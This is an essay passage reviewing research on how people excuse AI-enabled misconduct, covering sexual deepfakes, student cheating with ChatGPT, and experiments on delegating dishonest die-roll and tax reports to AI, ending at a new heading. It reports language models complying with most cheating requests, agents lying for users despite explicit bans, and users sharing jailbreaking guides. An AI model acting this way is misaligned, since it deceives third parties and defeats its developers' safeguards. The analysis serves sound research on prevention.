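Eugene made profiles on three dating apps in the name of a former partner and filled them with altered sexual pictures of him. The partner had cheated on Eugene and left. Revenge was both Eugene's motive and his excuse, as it often is. "So, he deserved this," he told Flynn and colleagues, adding that he "wouldn't do this to just anyone". Sykes and Matza noticed that young delinquents were also selective, with rules about whom they could steal from.

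Jesse's case is harder to classify. After a relationship with an employee ended, he sent fake sexual images of her to workplace WhatsApp groups and to a group that included her adult daughter. He said he was fully aware of the harm he might cause. He also said that anger had put him out of control, that he was reacting to "what she did", that he normally wouldn't hurt anybody, and that the images were "art". These are at least three different excuses, and he gave them all in one conversation after the event, so there is no way to tell which, if any, he had in mind when he sent the images.

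Deon belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared pictures of a member's former girlfriend. They had taken the pictures from her account on OnlyFans, a subscription site that many people use to sell sexual content. A couple of members objected, but most agreed that she was "fair game" because she had put the pictures online herself. Deon called the editing "pretty immature, but not harmful" and said he didn't see a problem with editing somebody's OnlyFans pictures without consent.

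Deon's last remark may not be an excuse, because he seems to reject the need for consent altogether when the person pictured sells sexual images. He would simply disagree with a message saying that such images require consent, since it wouldn't remind him of anything he believes. Idris, who already agrees that some fakes are harmful, would be easier to persuade.

These excuses help a perpetrator more if other people accept them. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, studied Reddit discussions, including one started by a woman who had found that her partner had made sexual fakes of her. Most replies gave her advice or discussed how serious his behavior was, but a smaller group defended him. Some argued that making such images of someone he was already intimate with was not inherently wrong.

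*Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 1,925 adults in the US, the UK and Australia. The researchers varied the victim's gender and race to see how these affect attitudes toward the abuse. Such experiments measure onlookers' judgments, so they can help explain which excuses perpetrators expect to get away with, but they aren't evidence of what perpetrators think.

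Police inaction can also make an excuse more believable. Three of the Australian victims tried to report the abuse, but the police took no action. They advised one woman to change her phone number and told another to delete the photo. A perpetrator who heard about this could reasonably conclude that the police didn't think much harm had been done either.

### Denial of responsibility

Flynn and colleagues write that participants shifted blame onto AI by pointing out how easy it made the images to produce, but the remarks they quote don't clearly show this. Deon said of the online tools, "It's easy". Malik was surprised at how simple the task was and found it "quite scary". The interviewers had asked what software people used, so both may just have been describing it. To make an excuse, they would have had to add something like "so it wasn't really my doing". Experiments in which people delegate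 a dishonest task to a machine test blame-shifting more directly.

Mink and colleagues report a clearer case. One participant had helped a paying client build an image model of someone the participant didn't know, from a folder of pictures the client supplied. The participant recalled thinking, "I guess we're going to use this person," and never asked what the client did with the model afterwards. In Kaptein and van Helvoort's scheme, this is an appeal to a limited role, in which the client chose the person and the participant only did the work.

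On Reddit, people more often blamed themselves, or something in themselves they said they couldn't control. Le and Döring collected 134 opening posts about sexual deepfakes, 30 of them by perpetrators, and closely analyzed two of those 30 threads. In one, a man described making fakes of a woman he had liked. He mentioned low self-esteem, past bullying, her rejection of him and the amount of pornography he watched, and stressed that he had neither kept nor shared the pictures. He felt so guilty that he had thought about suicide. In the other, a man said that making fakes of his female friends excited him, and called himself addicted.

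A claim of addiction can be an excuse, a fair description or both, and a man who is convinced he can't stop has less reason to try. Le and Döring found that in five of the seven threads they read closely, the perpetrator's main aim was sexual gratification, often alongside pornography use that he regarded as a problem.

The guilty man's post is good evidence that some people who make these images accept the rule against making them. It is also a reason not to expect too much from guilt, because he felt it afterwards, when it could only make him miserable. The post doesn't show whether an excuse kept him from feeling guilty at the time.

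Other users sympathized with the remorseful man and encouraged him to improve himself. Many of those who replied to the excited man asked which tool he had used, and some gave instructions. The comparison is small because the researchers chose only one thread for each theme, and they favored threads with the most comments. They also didn't check whether any of the stories were invented. To protect the people who wrote the posts, the researchers used ChatGPT to rephrase the quotes. Readers can therefore see roughly what people argued, but not the exact wording, which often shows whether someone is making an excuse or giving an explanation.

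### Appeal to higher loyalties

In Sykes and Matza's version of this excuse, people break the law for someone else, such as a friend or a sibling. Flynn and colleagues apply it to perpetrators who wanted to fit in with their friends, but this stretches the idea. Luca made fakes of male friends in sexual acts with other men for their stag parties, had some printed on T-shirts, and enjoyed being the center of attention. Louis remembered his friends being "in awe" and asking how he had done it. Neither was making a sacrifice for anyone, so their friends' approval looks more like a motive than an excuse.

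Friends still matter a great deal in these accounts. Flynn and colleagues draw on male peer support theory, which the criminologist Walter DeKeseredy developed to explain why some men abuse women. According to the theory, men whose friends share and reinforce beliefs that favor abuse come to see it as normal and justified. The support can be advice, pressure to conform or simple praise. Louis described praise and added that nobody in the group had said "don't send that".

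He also distinguished real nude photos from fakes. Sharing real ones of women he had slept with was a "trophy", and his friends gave him high fives. With the fakes, he said, the pride was in the image itself, and the group wasn't "anti-women". Praising the workmanship let everyone talk about something other than the woman in the picture. But Ashanti, whose male classmate had made fakes of her, said he did it to please other men and make them laugh.

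A group like this can supply excuses, but it can also make them unnecessary. If everyone Louis respects admires the pictures, he may have no guilt to neutralize, much as Topalli's street robbers had none about robbery. Men inclined to make such images may also seek out friends who enjoy them. Interviews with one member of a group can't show whether this happens, and Flynn and colleagues had no comparison group of men whose friends disapproved.

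One of Mink and colleagues' participants had a stronger case for appealing to a higher loyalty. This person was a red teamer, someone who attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, and had made sexual images of a politician and a celebrity. The participant justified this by saying people should know that "the model is not as safe as imagined", and claimed that companies received reports of the weaknesses and could fix them.

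In this case, the researchers could compare the excuse with the conduct. The participant posted fakes on social media with little or no explanation, sometimes just the name of the model. Somebody who came across one would see a sexual picture of a real person and learn nothing about AI safety. The participant also admitted to sometimes making a scene with two celebrities out of curiosity. The concern about safety may have been sincere, but it explains the private reports much better than the public pictures. Chat logs would rarely allow this comparison, because a log ends before the user does anything with the result.

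### Condemnation of the condemners

The Australian perpetrators seldom attacked their critics. Some thought it oversensitive to call their behavior abuse, but Flynn and colleagues found less evidence of this technique than of the others. This may be because hardly anybody had condemned them. None had faced a penalty, their friends mostly laughed, and only one victim had threatened to go to the police.

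Contempt for the rules is much easier to find among people who make other kinds of AI sexual content. Several of Mink and colleagues' participants saw AI companies' restrictions as censorship. One wrote and shared guides to jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and enjoyed "helping break big AI company TOS" (terms of service). Another liked "being regarded as a badass" for it.

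These people are proud of breaking the rule and teach others to break it, so they don't seem to be neutralizing anything. They resemble Sykes and Matza's conscientious objectors more than their delinquents. Many of them also accepted a different rule. Two participants had turned down paid requests for sexual images of real people, and a toolmaker whose users kept asking for an undressing feature told them, "Absolutely not." A company that treats all sexual requests as the same offence would be asking such users to feel guilty both about something they defend and about something they already refuse to do.

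Mink and colleagues recruited from communities that ban sexual images of people who haven't consented, but three of the 28 participants disclosed making such images. One of the three later tried to take the admission back. The researchers expected that others had kept quiet out of embarrassment or fear of the law.

### Curiosity

Some perpetrators said they acted out of curiosity. "You just want to see what's possible," one called Nova told Flynn and colleagues, describing a "buzz" from being able to make such an image. Curiosity was especially common among participants over 35, who had grown up without these tools. Deon said he got involved partly because he used AI at work. Earlier research had found that curiosity leads some young people to share intimate images, but their curiosity was mainly sexual, whereas these participants were curious about how the images are made.

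Curiosity about what a tool can do is a motive, but it becomes an excuse when a person describes making a sexual picture of someone as trying out software. One of Mink and colleagues' participants said "I was just experimenting" about building a model that produced sexual images of a celebrity, but also posted the model on a public forum for other people to use. Choosing a celebrity may have made the act easier to excuse, since research by Fido and colleagues, cited in Brigham's paper, found that people judged sexual deepfakes of celebrities to be less harmful than those of others.

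Experimenting was also one of the two most common reasons among makers in the survey by Umbach and colleagues. But Flynn and colleagues rarely found curiosity as the only motive, and everyone they interviewed had shared the results. Someone who only wants to see what the tool can do can make one picture and send it to nobody. This gives reason to doubt that many of the makers were just careless users who had hardly thought about the person in the picture.

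### "No real child was harmed"

One defence of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a form of denial of the victim. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes the argument that such material differs fundamentally from other CSAM because it seems to involve no direct victim. According to this argument, the child in the picture doesn't exist and nobody had to abuse a child to make it, so it hurts no one.

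According to the paper, this argument leaves out several kinds of harm. Offenders use AI to produce sexual material of real children whom nobody had previously abused. They also produce new material of people whose abuse other offenders had already recorded, which victimizes them again. The *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, also includes revictimization among the harms. The argument fails in these cases because the children are real.

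Real children may be harmed even when the child in a picture is invented, because developers may have trained the tool on pictures of real abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2023 study that found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset developers had used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Offenders can also use a picture to hurt someone after making it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* links AI to grooming, coercion and sexual extortion.

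The objection to this excuse is hardest to defend when the child is invented, the model was trained on nothing abusive and the picture never leaves the user's computer. It then has to rest on indirect risks, such as the material's effect on the person who uses it, which are harder to establish. But users who make this excuse can hardly ever know that all three conditions hold, because very few people know what is in their model's training data.

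People make this claim in public debate, but it is not a research finding about what offenders tell themselves. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed disclosed making CSAM, which is unsurprising given the legal danger of admitting it. Umbach and colleagues' question about sharing fake sexual images covered only images of adults.

### Students who cheat with chatbots

Cheating harms other people much less directly than a sexual deepfake does, but it is easier to study because many students have the opportunity to cheat and researchers can survey them. In *Cheating with ChatGPT and Techniques of Neutralization*, Hawdon, Costello and Reichelmann (2025) asked undergraduates across the United States how often they had cheated in the past year and whether they had used AI tools to do it. By every measure, students were more likely to have cheated if they accepted excuses for cheating,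 accepted excuses for online misconduct in general, or had friends who broke rules. Students with a stronger sense of guilt cheated less.

The result for guilt is consistent with the assumption that expecting to feel guilty deters students from cheating, but also with the possibility that students who have cheated many times may have stopped feeling bad about it. Hawdon and colleagues found that low self-control was associated with using AI to cheat, but not with how often students cheated overall. One possible reason is that chatbots suit impulsive students, who can get an essay in a minute without the planning it takes to copy from a friend or hire a ghostwriter. If so, some AI cheating involves very little prior reasoning for an interface to interrupt.

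Goyal, Chauhan and Motiwalla (2026), in *Examining business students' intentions to misuse ChatGPT*, surveyed 413 business students in India who had already used ChatGPT for assignments. Every type of excuse (or "neutralization technique") they measured was associated with a stronger intention to misuse ChatGPT. Students intended less misuse if they expected severe formal penalties, felt certain they would be ashamed, or thought misuse was morally wrong. Overall, excuses had more influence than deterrence. Male students relied more on excuses than female students did and responded less to deterrence.

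The importance of shame fits Nagin's point about informal sanctions. The effect of severe penalties is more surprising, since he concluded that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. Students may find it hard to judge their chance of being caught, because teachers can rarely prove that a chatbot wrote an essay.

Overlap between the survey questions may also partly explain why excuses were more strongly linked to intention than deterrence was. A student who agrees that using ChatGPT is acceptable under a heavy workload, and then says they intend to use it, has answered two similar questions on the same form. A question about the university's penalties is less closely related to the student's own plans. The survey also measured intentions rather than behaviour, and many people never do what they intend, or do things they didn't intend.

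Both surveys collected answers at a single point in time, so neither can show whether the excuse came before the misuse. A student who has already handed in five ChatGPT-written essays and plans to hand in more may have invented the excuse while filling in the survey.

*AI's learning paradox*, by Theoharakis, Mylonopoulos and Papadopoulou, studies graduate business students and argues that engagement with AI amplifies the effect of moral disengagement on misconduct because it affects students' motives, means and opportunities. A student who is good at finding excuses may do little harm while cheating is slow and risky, but much more once AI makes a convincing essay easy to produce. On this view, AI can increase misconduct without creating new excuses, by giving people who already have them more chances to act.

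### Which excuses are new

Most of these people's excuses have counterparts from before generative AI. The table pairs some of them with older ones that Flynn and colleagues report from earlier research on sexual abuse using cameras, phones and the internet.

| Excuse for a sexual deepfake | Older counterpart |
|---|---|
| It was only a joke | People who shared real intimate photos said it was "for fun" |
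| The picture isn't real | People saw sexual abuse as less serious when it happened online |
| She put her pictures online herself | People blamed victims who had chosen to send someone an intimate photo |
| My friends admired the skill | Men who secretly photographed up women's skirts praised each other's craftsmanship |

The excuses that seem most specific to AI are about the tool, such as trying out what a model can do, exposing its weaknesses or pointing out how easy it made everything. Even these resemble older excuses. Mink and colleagues compare their participants to hackers, some of whom report the flaws they find while others exploit them. But more people can now use the excuse of testing a system. Claiming to test the security of a bank's computers used to require some ability to break into them, whereas anyone who can type a request can claim to be testing a chatbot.

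None of these researchers studied people who used AI to run scams or write malware, or employees who broke their firm's rules on AI, so the excuses they found may not apply to those groups. A scammer can say that the victims were greedy or could afford the loss, but can't say that the result was fake, because the victims lost real money. An employee who pastes a client's records into a forbidden chatbot to finish a report on time can claim, perhaps truthfully, to have done it for the company.

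## How vague instructions make dishonesty easier to request

The students and perpetrators in these interviews and surveys mostly had to find their own excuses, but software can also provide one. Suppose the employee with the family dinner files expenses through an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and tells it only to "get back as much as you can". If the agent records the dinner as a client meeting, the employee profits from a lie without telling it or asking for it. It would then be almost true for the employee to say "I didn't mean it", the slogan for denial of responsibility.

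*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people request more dishonesty when they can leave the details to a machine. It starts from the idea that people pass up profitable lies partly because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as liars. An instruction that never mentions lying makes it easier to avoid this by offering plausible deniability, meaning that people can deny having intended the result because they never spelled it out.

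### The die-roll task

Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. The researchers paid one cent for every point reported, whatever the die had shown. A fair die averages 3.5, so ten honest reports would earn about 35 cents, while reporting a six every time would earn 60 cents. Cheating could therefore gain a participant at most about 25 cents on average.

Köbis and colleagues cite research in which behavior in die-roll games predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, though the games themselves are far from fraud. People tend to be more honest when the die appears on a screen than when they roll it in private, presumably because they realize somebody could check.

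In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a simple program to report them.

| Condition | What participants did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Own reports | Entered the ten results | About 95% |
| Rules | Chose the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
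| Goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Study 2 had 801 participants and the same four conditions, except that people in the three machine conditions could choose to report for themselves. Roughly half used the machine, and they were about as honest as participants in Study 1.

Most of this pattern fits the idea of deniability. To cheat with rules, a participant has to enter something like "if the die shows 1, report 6", while with the dial they only have to favor profit. But honesty also fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules, even though a dishonest rule is as explicit as a lie. The researchers hadn't anticipated this drop. It may have happened because people writing rules only have to decide to cheat once, whereas people reporting their own rolls have to lie repeatedly.

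The figure of 15% is also easy to misread. Köbis and colleagues counted anyone who moved the dial off "maximize accuracy" as cheating at least partially, so "85% cheated" covers everything from a small turn of the dial to a demand for all sixes. Some of the people who chose a middle setting may not have thought hard about what it meant. If everyone had set the dial at random, one person in seven, or 14%, would have counted as honest. For the training data, it would have been one in three. The main findings held when the researchers analyzed the size of the reported rolls instead, so the effect isn't just a product of how they sorted people.

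### Instructions in people's own words

People usually instruct chatbots by typing, so Study 3 replaced the dial with a text box. Each of 390 participants did the task in three ways, in random order. They reported their own rolls, wrote instructions for a chatbot and wrote instructions for another person. They then said which numbers they had wanted each agent to report.

Participants said that 25% of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, about the same as with rules and far less than with the dial. Independent raters put the figure at 40%, so some participants may have understated what they wanted. Participants did not ask the chatbot for significantly more cheating than they asked of a person (p = 0.12), and the raters found no difference either.

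This result narrows the claim considerably. A text box lets people give vague instructions, and some do. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), one participant told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". But most people gave no such hint. The dial differed from the text box because it gave nobody a way to be specific.

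Two features of Study 3 may have reduced cheating. Participants first watched a short video of the chatbot carrying out honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest instructions, which made it harder for them to claim they didn't know what it would do. They also reported their own rolls in the same session, and those who had just done so honestly may have wanted to be consistent.

Using an agent to avoid doing something unpleasant also predates AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who shared money through a human agent tended to pick agents who would give the least away. The paper itself found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a different game, so handing a decision to a machine doesn't always make people more selfish.

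Humans and machines differed much more in how they responded to the instructions. The researchers recruited 975 people to act as agents and paid them more if their reports matched what the instructor wanted. About half still refused to carry out fully dishonest instructions, while OpenAI's GPT-4 nearly always complied. So even if people request no more dishonesty from a machine than from a human assistant, they may get more.

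### Tax evasion

Study 4 used a situation closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35% tax on it that went to the Red Cross. A participant who earned a dollar kept 65 cents if they declared all of it, but could keep the whole dollar by declaring nothing, which left the Red Cross with no money from them.

The 695 participants in the analysis wrote instructions for both a chatbot and a person. On average, they wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the person to declare 85.0%. The difference was statistically significant, but human raters and GPT-4 found no significant difference in the dishonesty of the instructions. Köbis and colleagues point out that a loss of two percentage points could still matter to a tax authority. But they had excluded 257 of their 993 recruits for writing nonsensical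 instructions, mostly after misunderstanding the task, which is a lot of exclusions for such a small effect.

Participants in the tax study did not use a dial, so the largest effect in the paper comes from a game in which only the researchers lost money. The effect could be smaller when a charity, a customer or a colleague loses money because of the lie.

### Telling the machine not to cheat

Köbis and colleagues also tested guardrails, in this case sentences added to the model's instructions to discourage cheating. They gave four models requests for full cheating that participants had already written. Without a guardrail, three of the models complied with 98% of the requests in the die-roll task, and the fourth, Meta's Llama 3.3, complied with 79%.

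The researchers tried three wordings. A general one reminded the model that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. A specific one said that inaccurate reporting of the die roll is dishonest. The third was a ban: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each wording either at the end of the user's message or in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions and isn't shown to users.

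The explicit ban worked best at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of the six combinations, but the other three models kept cheating in most cases unless the explicit ban was at the end of the user's message. In the tax task, the milder wordings also worked fairly well in that position, except with Llama.

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview about the research, *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan called the best guardrail, a sentence forbidding the specific kind of cheating, impractical because users who want to cheat are unlikely to add it. A product could add the sentence automatically, as the researchers did, but its developers would have to know in advance which kind of dishonesty to forbid. They could do this for an expenses agent, which deals with a few familiar kinds of false claim, but could hardly do it for a general chatbot.

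These tests measured only the models' behavior. Participants had finished writing before the researchers added anything, so the results don't show whether people would ask for less cheating if they saw the ban on their screen.

The 98% figure also may not describe current products, because the researchers ran the tests in January 2025 on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and three models from 2024. The most similar tests of newer models used different tasks, and their results are mixed. *Blind Refusal* (2026) measured how often 18 models helped users evade rules. In the control cases, where none of the paper's reasons for setting a rule aside applied, 17 models helped at most 10% of the time and Grok-4 helped 33.5% of the time. This suggests that many newer models resist open requests to get around a rule, but someone using a "maximize profit" dial never makes an open request.

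Explicit bans have also failed. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents tried to secure a task for the employee they represented while keeping the employee's real reason confidential. When the researchers told the agents never to lie on the employee's behalf, 28 made false claims, compared with 30 without the instruction. The agents could have declined to give a reason, but the ban competed with their confidentiality instructions, a tension absent from the die-roll task. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reached a similar conclusion about European rules on AI and data protection, based on 2026 tests in simulated businesses. A company that relies on a ban needs to test it with its own model, on the task its customers will use the model for.

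### Is it really deniability?

Unlike the other methods, the dial hides what the program will do, takes one movement instead of six entries, and describes the dishonest option as "profit". Comparing the methods therefore can't show which of these differences mattered.

In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) kept the dial and randomly assigned 788 people to one of four versions. In half the versions, participants could preview the numbers the program would report at each setting. Half the versions, chosen independently of the preview, replaced "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" with "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating".

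The preview did not significantly change the settings people chose, which averaged 4.28 with it and 4.09 without it, on a scale where 7 meant all sixes. People tried an average of 7.5 settings with the preview and 2.8 without it. They also predicted their earnings more accurately when they had it, so they understood what the program would do and still cheated.

The average setting fell from 4.80 with the "profit" label to 3.56 with the "cheating" label. The share of people who chose complete honesty rose from 11% to 30%, and the share who asked for all sixes fell from 31% to 20%.

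"I didn't know what the machine would do" looks like a weak explanation, because people who did know behaved much the same. "I only asked for a good profit" looks stronger, though it is still a form of deniability. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) offers the usual interpretation, that choosing a goal or training data introduces ambiguity which people can use as a justification. Engelmann and colleagues' results suggest that what matters is moral ambiguity about what the choice means, rather than uncertainty about how the program works.

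People may also have thought they had permission. Engelmann and colleagues ask what is wrong with "maximizing profit" in a paid online experiment. A participant could reasonably think that researchers who offer a profit setting don't mind people using it. Participants rated a high setting as more permissible when the label said "profit" (3.89) than when it said "cheating" (3.26). The "cheating" label may have troubled their consciences, or they may have inferred from it what the researchers thought. Guilt ratings were low in every version, which fits either explanation.

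Köbis and colleagues also tried labeling the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and got similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on the exact wording. But both versions still describe cheating as profit.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, found little sign that people think any behavior is acceptable when a machine acts for them. Such a belief could have explained the results without any special role for the dial. Their two experiments had 2,658 participants in the UK and the US. In the first, people judged ways of dividing £10 as less appropriate when a language model made the division on somebody's behalf than when a person made it. But they were judging a model that acted for someone else, and they may be more forgiving of one that acts for them.

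The small stakes may have contributed to the differences but can't explain them alone, because a cheat could gain the same 25 cents in every condition. For so little money, people might refuse to type a lie but not bother to resist using a dial. With a few thousand dollars at stake, some would be more tempted and others would take the decision more seriously, and these experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

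Even under the "cheating" label, 70% of people asked for at least some inflated reports, whereas only about 5% of people in Köbis and colleagues' study cheated when they reported for themselves. The samples were different, but the gap is very large. Part of it may come from people who chose the midpoint, as 20% did under both labels, and part from the same unexplained effect that made rule-writers less honest. The two studies share some researchers, so the second isn't an independent replication of the first.

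Köbis and colleagues expected more people to hand over the task when the interface was vague, but about half did so whichever interface they were offered. This counts against the idea that people go looking for an excuse. They seem to have taken advantage of the dial when it was in front of them without seeking it out, so designers might be able to improve the same people's behavior by changing the interface.

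### Does blaming the AI work?

*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) suggested that people might use machines to avoid blame, and later experiments give some idea of whether this works.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to judge a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user had only told the system to make money, without saying how, and it chose hacking by itself, the user's blame fell to 49.7 and the AI's rose to 73.7.

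However, the story gave no hint that the second user hoped for something illegal, so the lower rating may be a fair judgment rather than a successful evasion. A better test would describe a user who chose vague words on purpose.

By contrast, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a team's work had a bad moral outcome, people held a human member more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another person. Both findings can be true if observers excuse a user when the AI appears to have made the decision, and blame the user when the AI seems more like a tool. An employee who blames the expenses agent is therefore taking a risk, especially if the manager thinks of the agent as a tool.

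Rahwan noted in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview that a log can show that a user typed "maximize my profit", but not whether the user meant it innocently or as a veiled request to cheat.

### Goal fields, sliders and set-up screens

In an expenses agent, a slider from "cautious" to "maximum refund" makes false claims look like ambition. If its upper settings would include meals with no business purpose, the designer could label those settings "includes claims that break company policy" or, better, remove them. Adding only a preview of the expected refund probably wouldn't reduce cheating, and might draw attention to the reward.

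Honest labels are harder to write for open-ended goals. In the die-roll game, the researchers knew that every setting above the first meant cheating. The designer of a pricing tool can't assume that "maximize profit" means cheating, and labeling it "maximize cheating" would be absurd, because profit is a proper aim for a shop and can usually be achieved lawfully. The designer can instead state limits next to the goal, for example that the tool will not invent discounts or coordinate prices with competitors. This suggestion extrapolates from the experiments, which changed the name of the goal but didn't test added limits.

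A set-up screen can also ask directly about doubtful cases. The expenses agent might ask what to do with a meal that has no client listed, and offer "leave it out" and "ask me" as the options. The employee would then have to supply a false client to get the dinner reimbursed. The gap between rules (75% honest) and the dial (15%) suggests this could help, although those conditions differed in more than how explicit they were. In the same interview, Nils Köbis went further and proposed limiting vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and law enforcement.

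Plain text boxes are less worrying than goal buttons. When people gave instructions in their own words, they asked for about as much dishonesty as when they set rules, and hardly more from a machine than from a person. A company that replaces a chat box with goal buttons might therefore increase dishonest requests, even if the model stays the same.

Köbis and colleagues also recommend letting people do the task themselves, or making that the default. After trying both, 74% of participants in Studies 3 and 4 said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future. In Study 2, 99 of the 200 people offered the dial used it, and about 85% of those users cheated, or roughly 42% of the whole group. In Study 1, where people had no choice but to use the dial, about 85% cheated. Some people who declined the dial in Study 2 may have cheated in their own reports, so the real reduction in cheating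 was probably a little smaller. This approach also depends on people being willing to do the work, and few employees will fill in a long expense form by hand when an agent can do it in seconds.

Users who can choose between agents may also choose dishonest ones. In a supplementary experiment, participants picked an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A marketplace that ranks expense-filing agents by average refund could therefore steer people toward agents that file false claims, even if no user asks for a false claim.

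All of this applies best to dishonest gains that a user can describe as something respectable, such as a refund, a sale or a better review. It applies much less to the student with the image generator, who can hardly get a nude picture of a classmate without asking for one. A company could test the idea with an expenses agent by randomly giving employees one of two set-up screens and comparing how many of their claims fail an audit.

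## Do warning messages stop people?

The student with the image generator has to ask for the picture more or less openly, so the software can recognize the request and respond with a warning message. This is text that states a rule, a risk, a harm or a source of help at the moment someone makes a risky request. Researchers have tested such messages mostly on people looking for CSAM, or for legal pornography that resembles it. In the best of these studies, warnings turned back a fair number of people, but none of the studies involved an AI tool.

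### The honeypot experiments

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a warning would stop men from entering a pornography site called Swap My Babe. The researchers ran the site as a honeypot and began advertising it in August 2019 on GetFit, an Australian fitness website for men that they also ran. The advertisement offered free access to anyone who contributed a sexual picture of a woman: "upload your sexiest real pic, free instant access".

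Over seven months, 528 of GetFit's roughly 29,000 visitors clicked on the advertisement. Software assigned each at random to one of three groups. The first group went straight to the front page of Swap My Babe, where they could click "enter" or "exit". The second first saw a full-screen warning, endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, which read "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18" and gave the regulator's web address. The third saw the same words with a nine-second cartoon in which police arrest a man for uploading a picture. Anyone who clicked "enter" saw a maintenance notice, so nobody uploaded anything.

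| Group | Men | Tried to enter | Relative reduction | Warnings per attempt prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 61 (60%) | | |
| Text | 177 | 76 (43%) | 28% | About 6 |
| Text and animation | 249 | 94 (38%) | 37% | 4 to 5 |

The relative reduction is the drop divided by the unwarned rate, which for the text is (59.8 − 42.9) / 59.8, or 28%. The last column is 1 divided by the drop as a proportion. The text lowered the rate by 16.9 percentage points, which gives 1 / 0.169, or 5.9, so about six men had to see it for one fewer to try to get in. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is wide, from about 5 to 29 points, and the true number of men warned per attempt prevented could be as low as three or four or as high as 20. The animation may have added nothing, since the difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant (p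 = 0.16).

The figure of six also depends on who sees the warning. Everyone in the experiment had already clicked on the advertisement, and most of the men who saw no warning continued. If an image generator instead showed a notice to all its users, and only one in a thousand would otherwise make a forbidden request, the same 28% reduction would prevent one request for about every 3,500 notices. Showing the warning only to people who have typed something suspicious is far more efficient.

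Nobody complained to GetFit, which suggests that the men didn't suspect a study. As is usual with honeypots, Prichard and colleagues knew almost nothing about the men. They inferred that the men were aged 18 to 32 from the targeting of the social media advertisements that brought most visitors to GetFit, and from the likely age of men returning from an earlier experiment.

The warned men also had an extra page to get past. Of the 177 who saw the text, 79 left at that page, and 22 more left at the front page of Swap My Babe. Some of the 79 may have reacted to the interruption rather than to the words. The experiment had no group that saw a blank page with the same buttons, which would have helped show how many left because of the interruption alone. In the unwarned group, six men never reached the front page, perhaps because it loaded slowly, and they count as having turned back.

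It is also unclear what the men who turned back had planned to do. A man who clicked "enter" wouldn't necessarily have shared a picture, and Prichard and colleagues accept that some men may only have been curious about the site. The warning concerned pictures of people who look under 18, so a man with a picture of his adult girlfriend could have told himself that it didn't apply to him. If such men turned back anyway, the warning probably worked by making the whole site seem legally risky, which is the interpretation Prichard and colleagues favor. In that case, the warning would have deterred men more than it removed an excuse, although the experiment can't rule out that some felt ashamed.

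The same team used GetFit to advertise a fake site for "barely legal" pornography, which features adults who look younger, as a lawful stand-in for CSAM. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) reports that 73% of 100 unwarned visitors tried to enter, compared with between 48% and 62% of the 319 visitors who saw one of four warnings, depending on the wording. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) tested three more messages, two of which pointed men toward therapeutic help. Between 35% and 47% of the men who saw a message tried to enter, compared with about three quarters of an unwarned group of 100.

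The two "barely legal" papers may share a control group, so the three results may not be separate confirmations. The 2024 paper gives an odds ratio of 5.02 for its most effective message. The odds of entering after that message were 0.35 / 0.65, or 0.54, so the odds without a warning must have been about 2.7, which means about 73% of unwarned people entered. The unwarned group in the 2021 paper was the same size and had the same rate. If both papers used the same 100 people, and those people happened to be unusually eager to enter, both would overstate how well the warnings worked.

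CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, gives these warnings its top rating, "Effective", based on the 2021 and 2022 trials. The rating means that a programme is likely to achieve its intended outcome, which for these warnings is that fewer people view CSAM. Neither trial measured that, and the same team ran both on the same website. The trials are good evidence that a full-screen warning can stop some young men from opening a dubious pornography site, but weaker evidence that warnings can prevent more serious behaviour.

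### Warnings to players of a chat app

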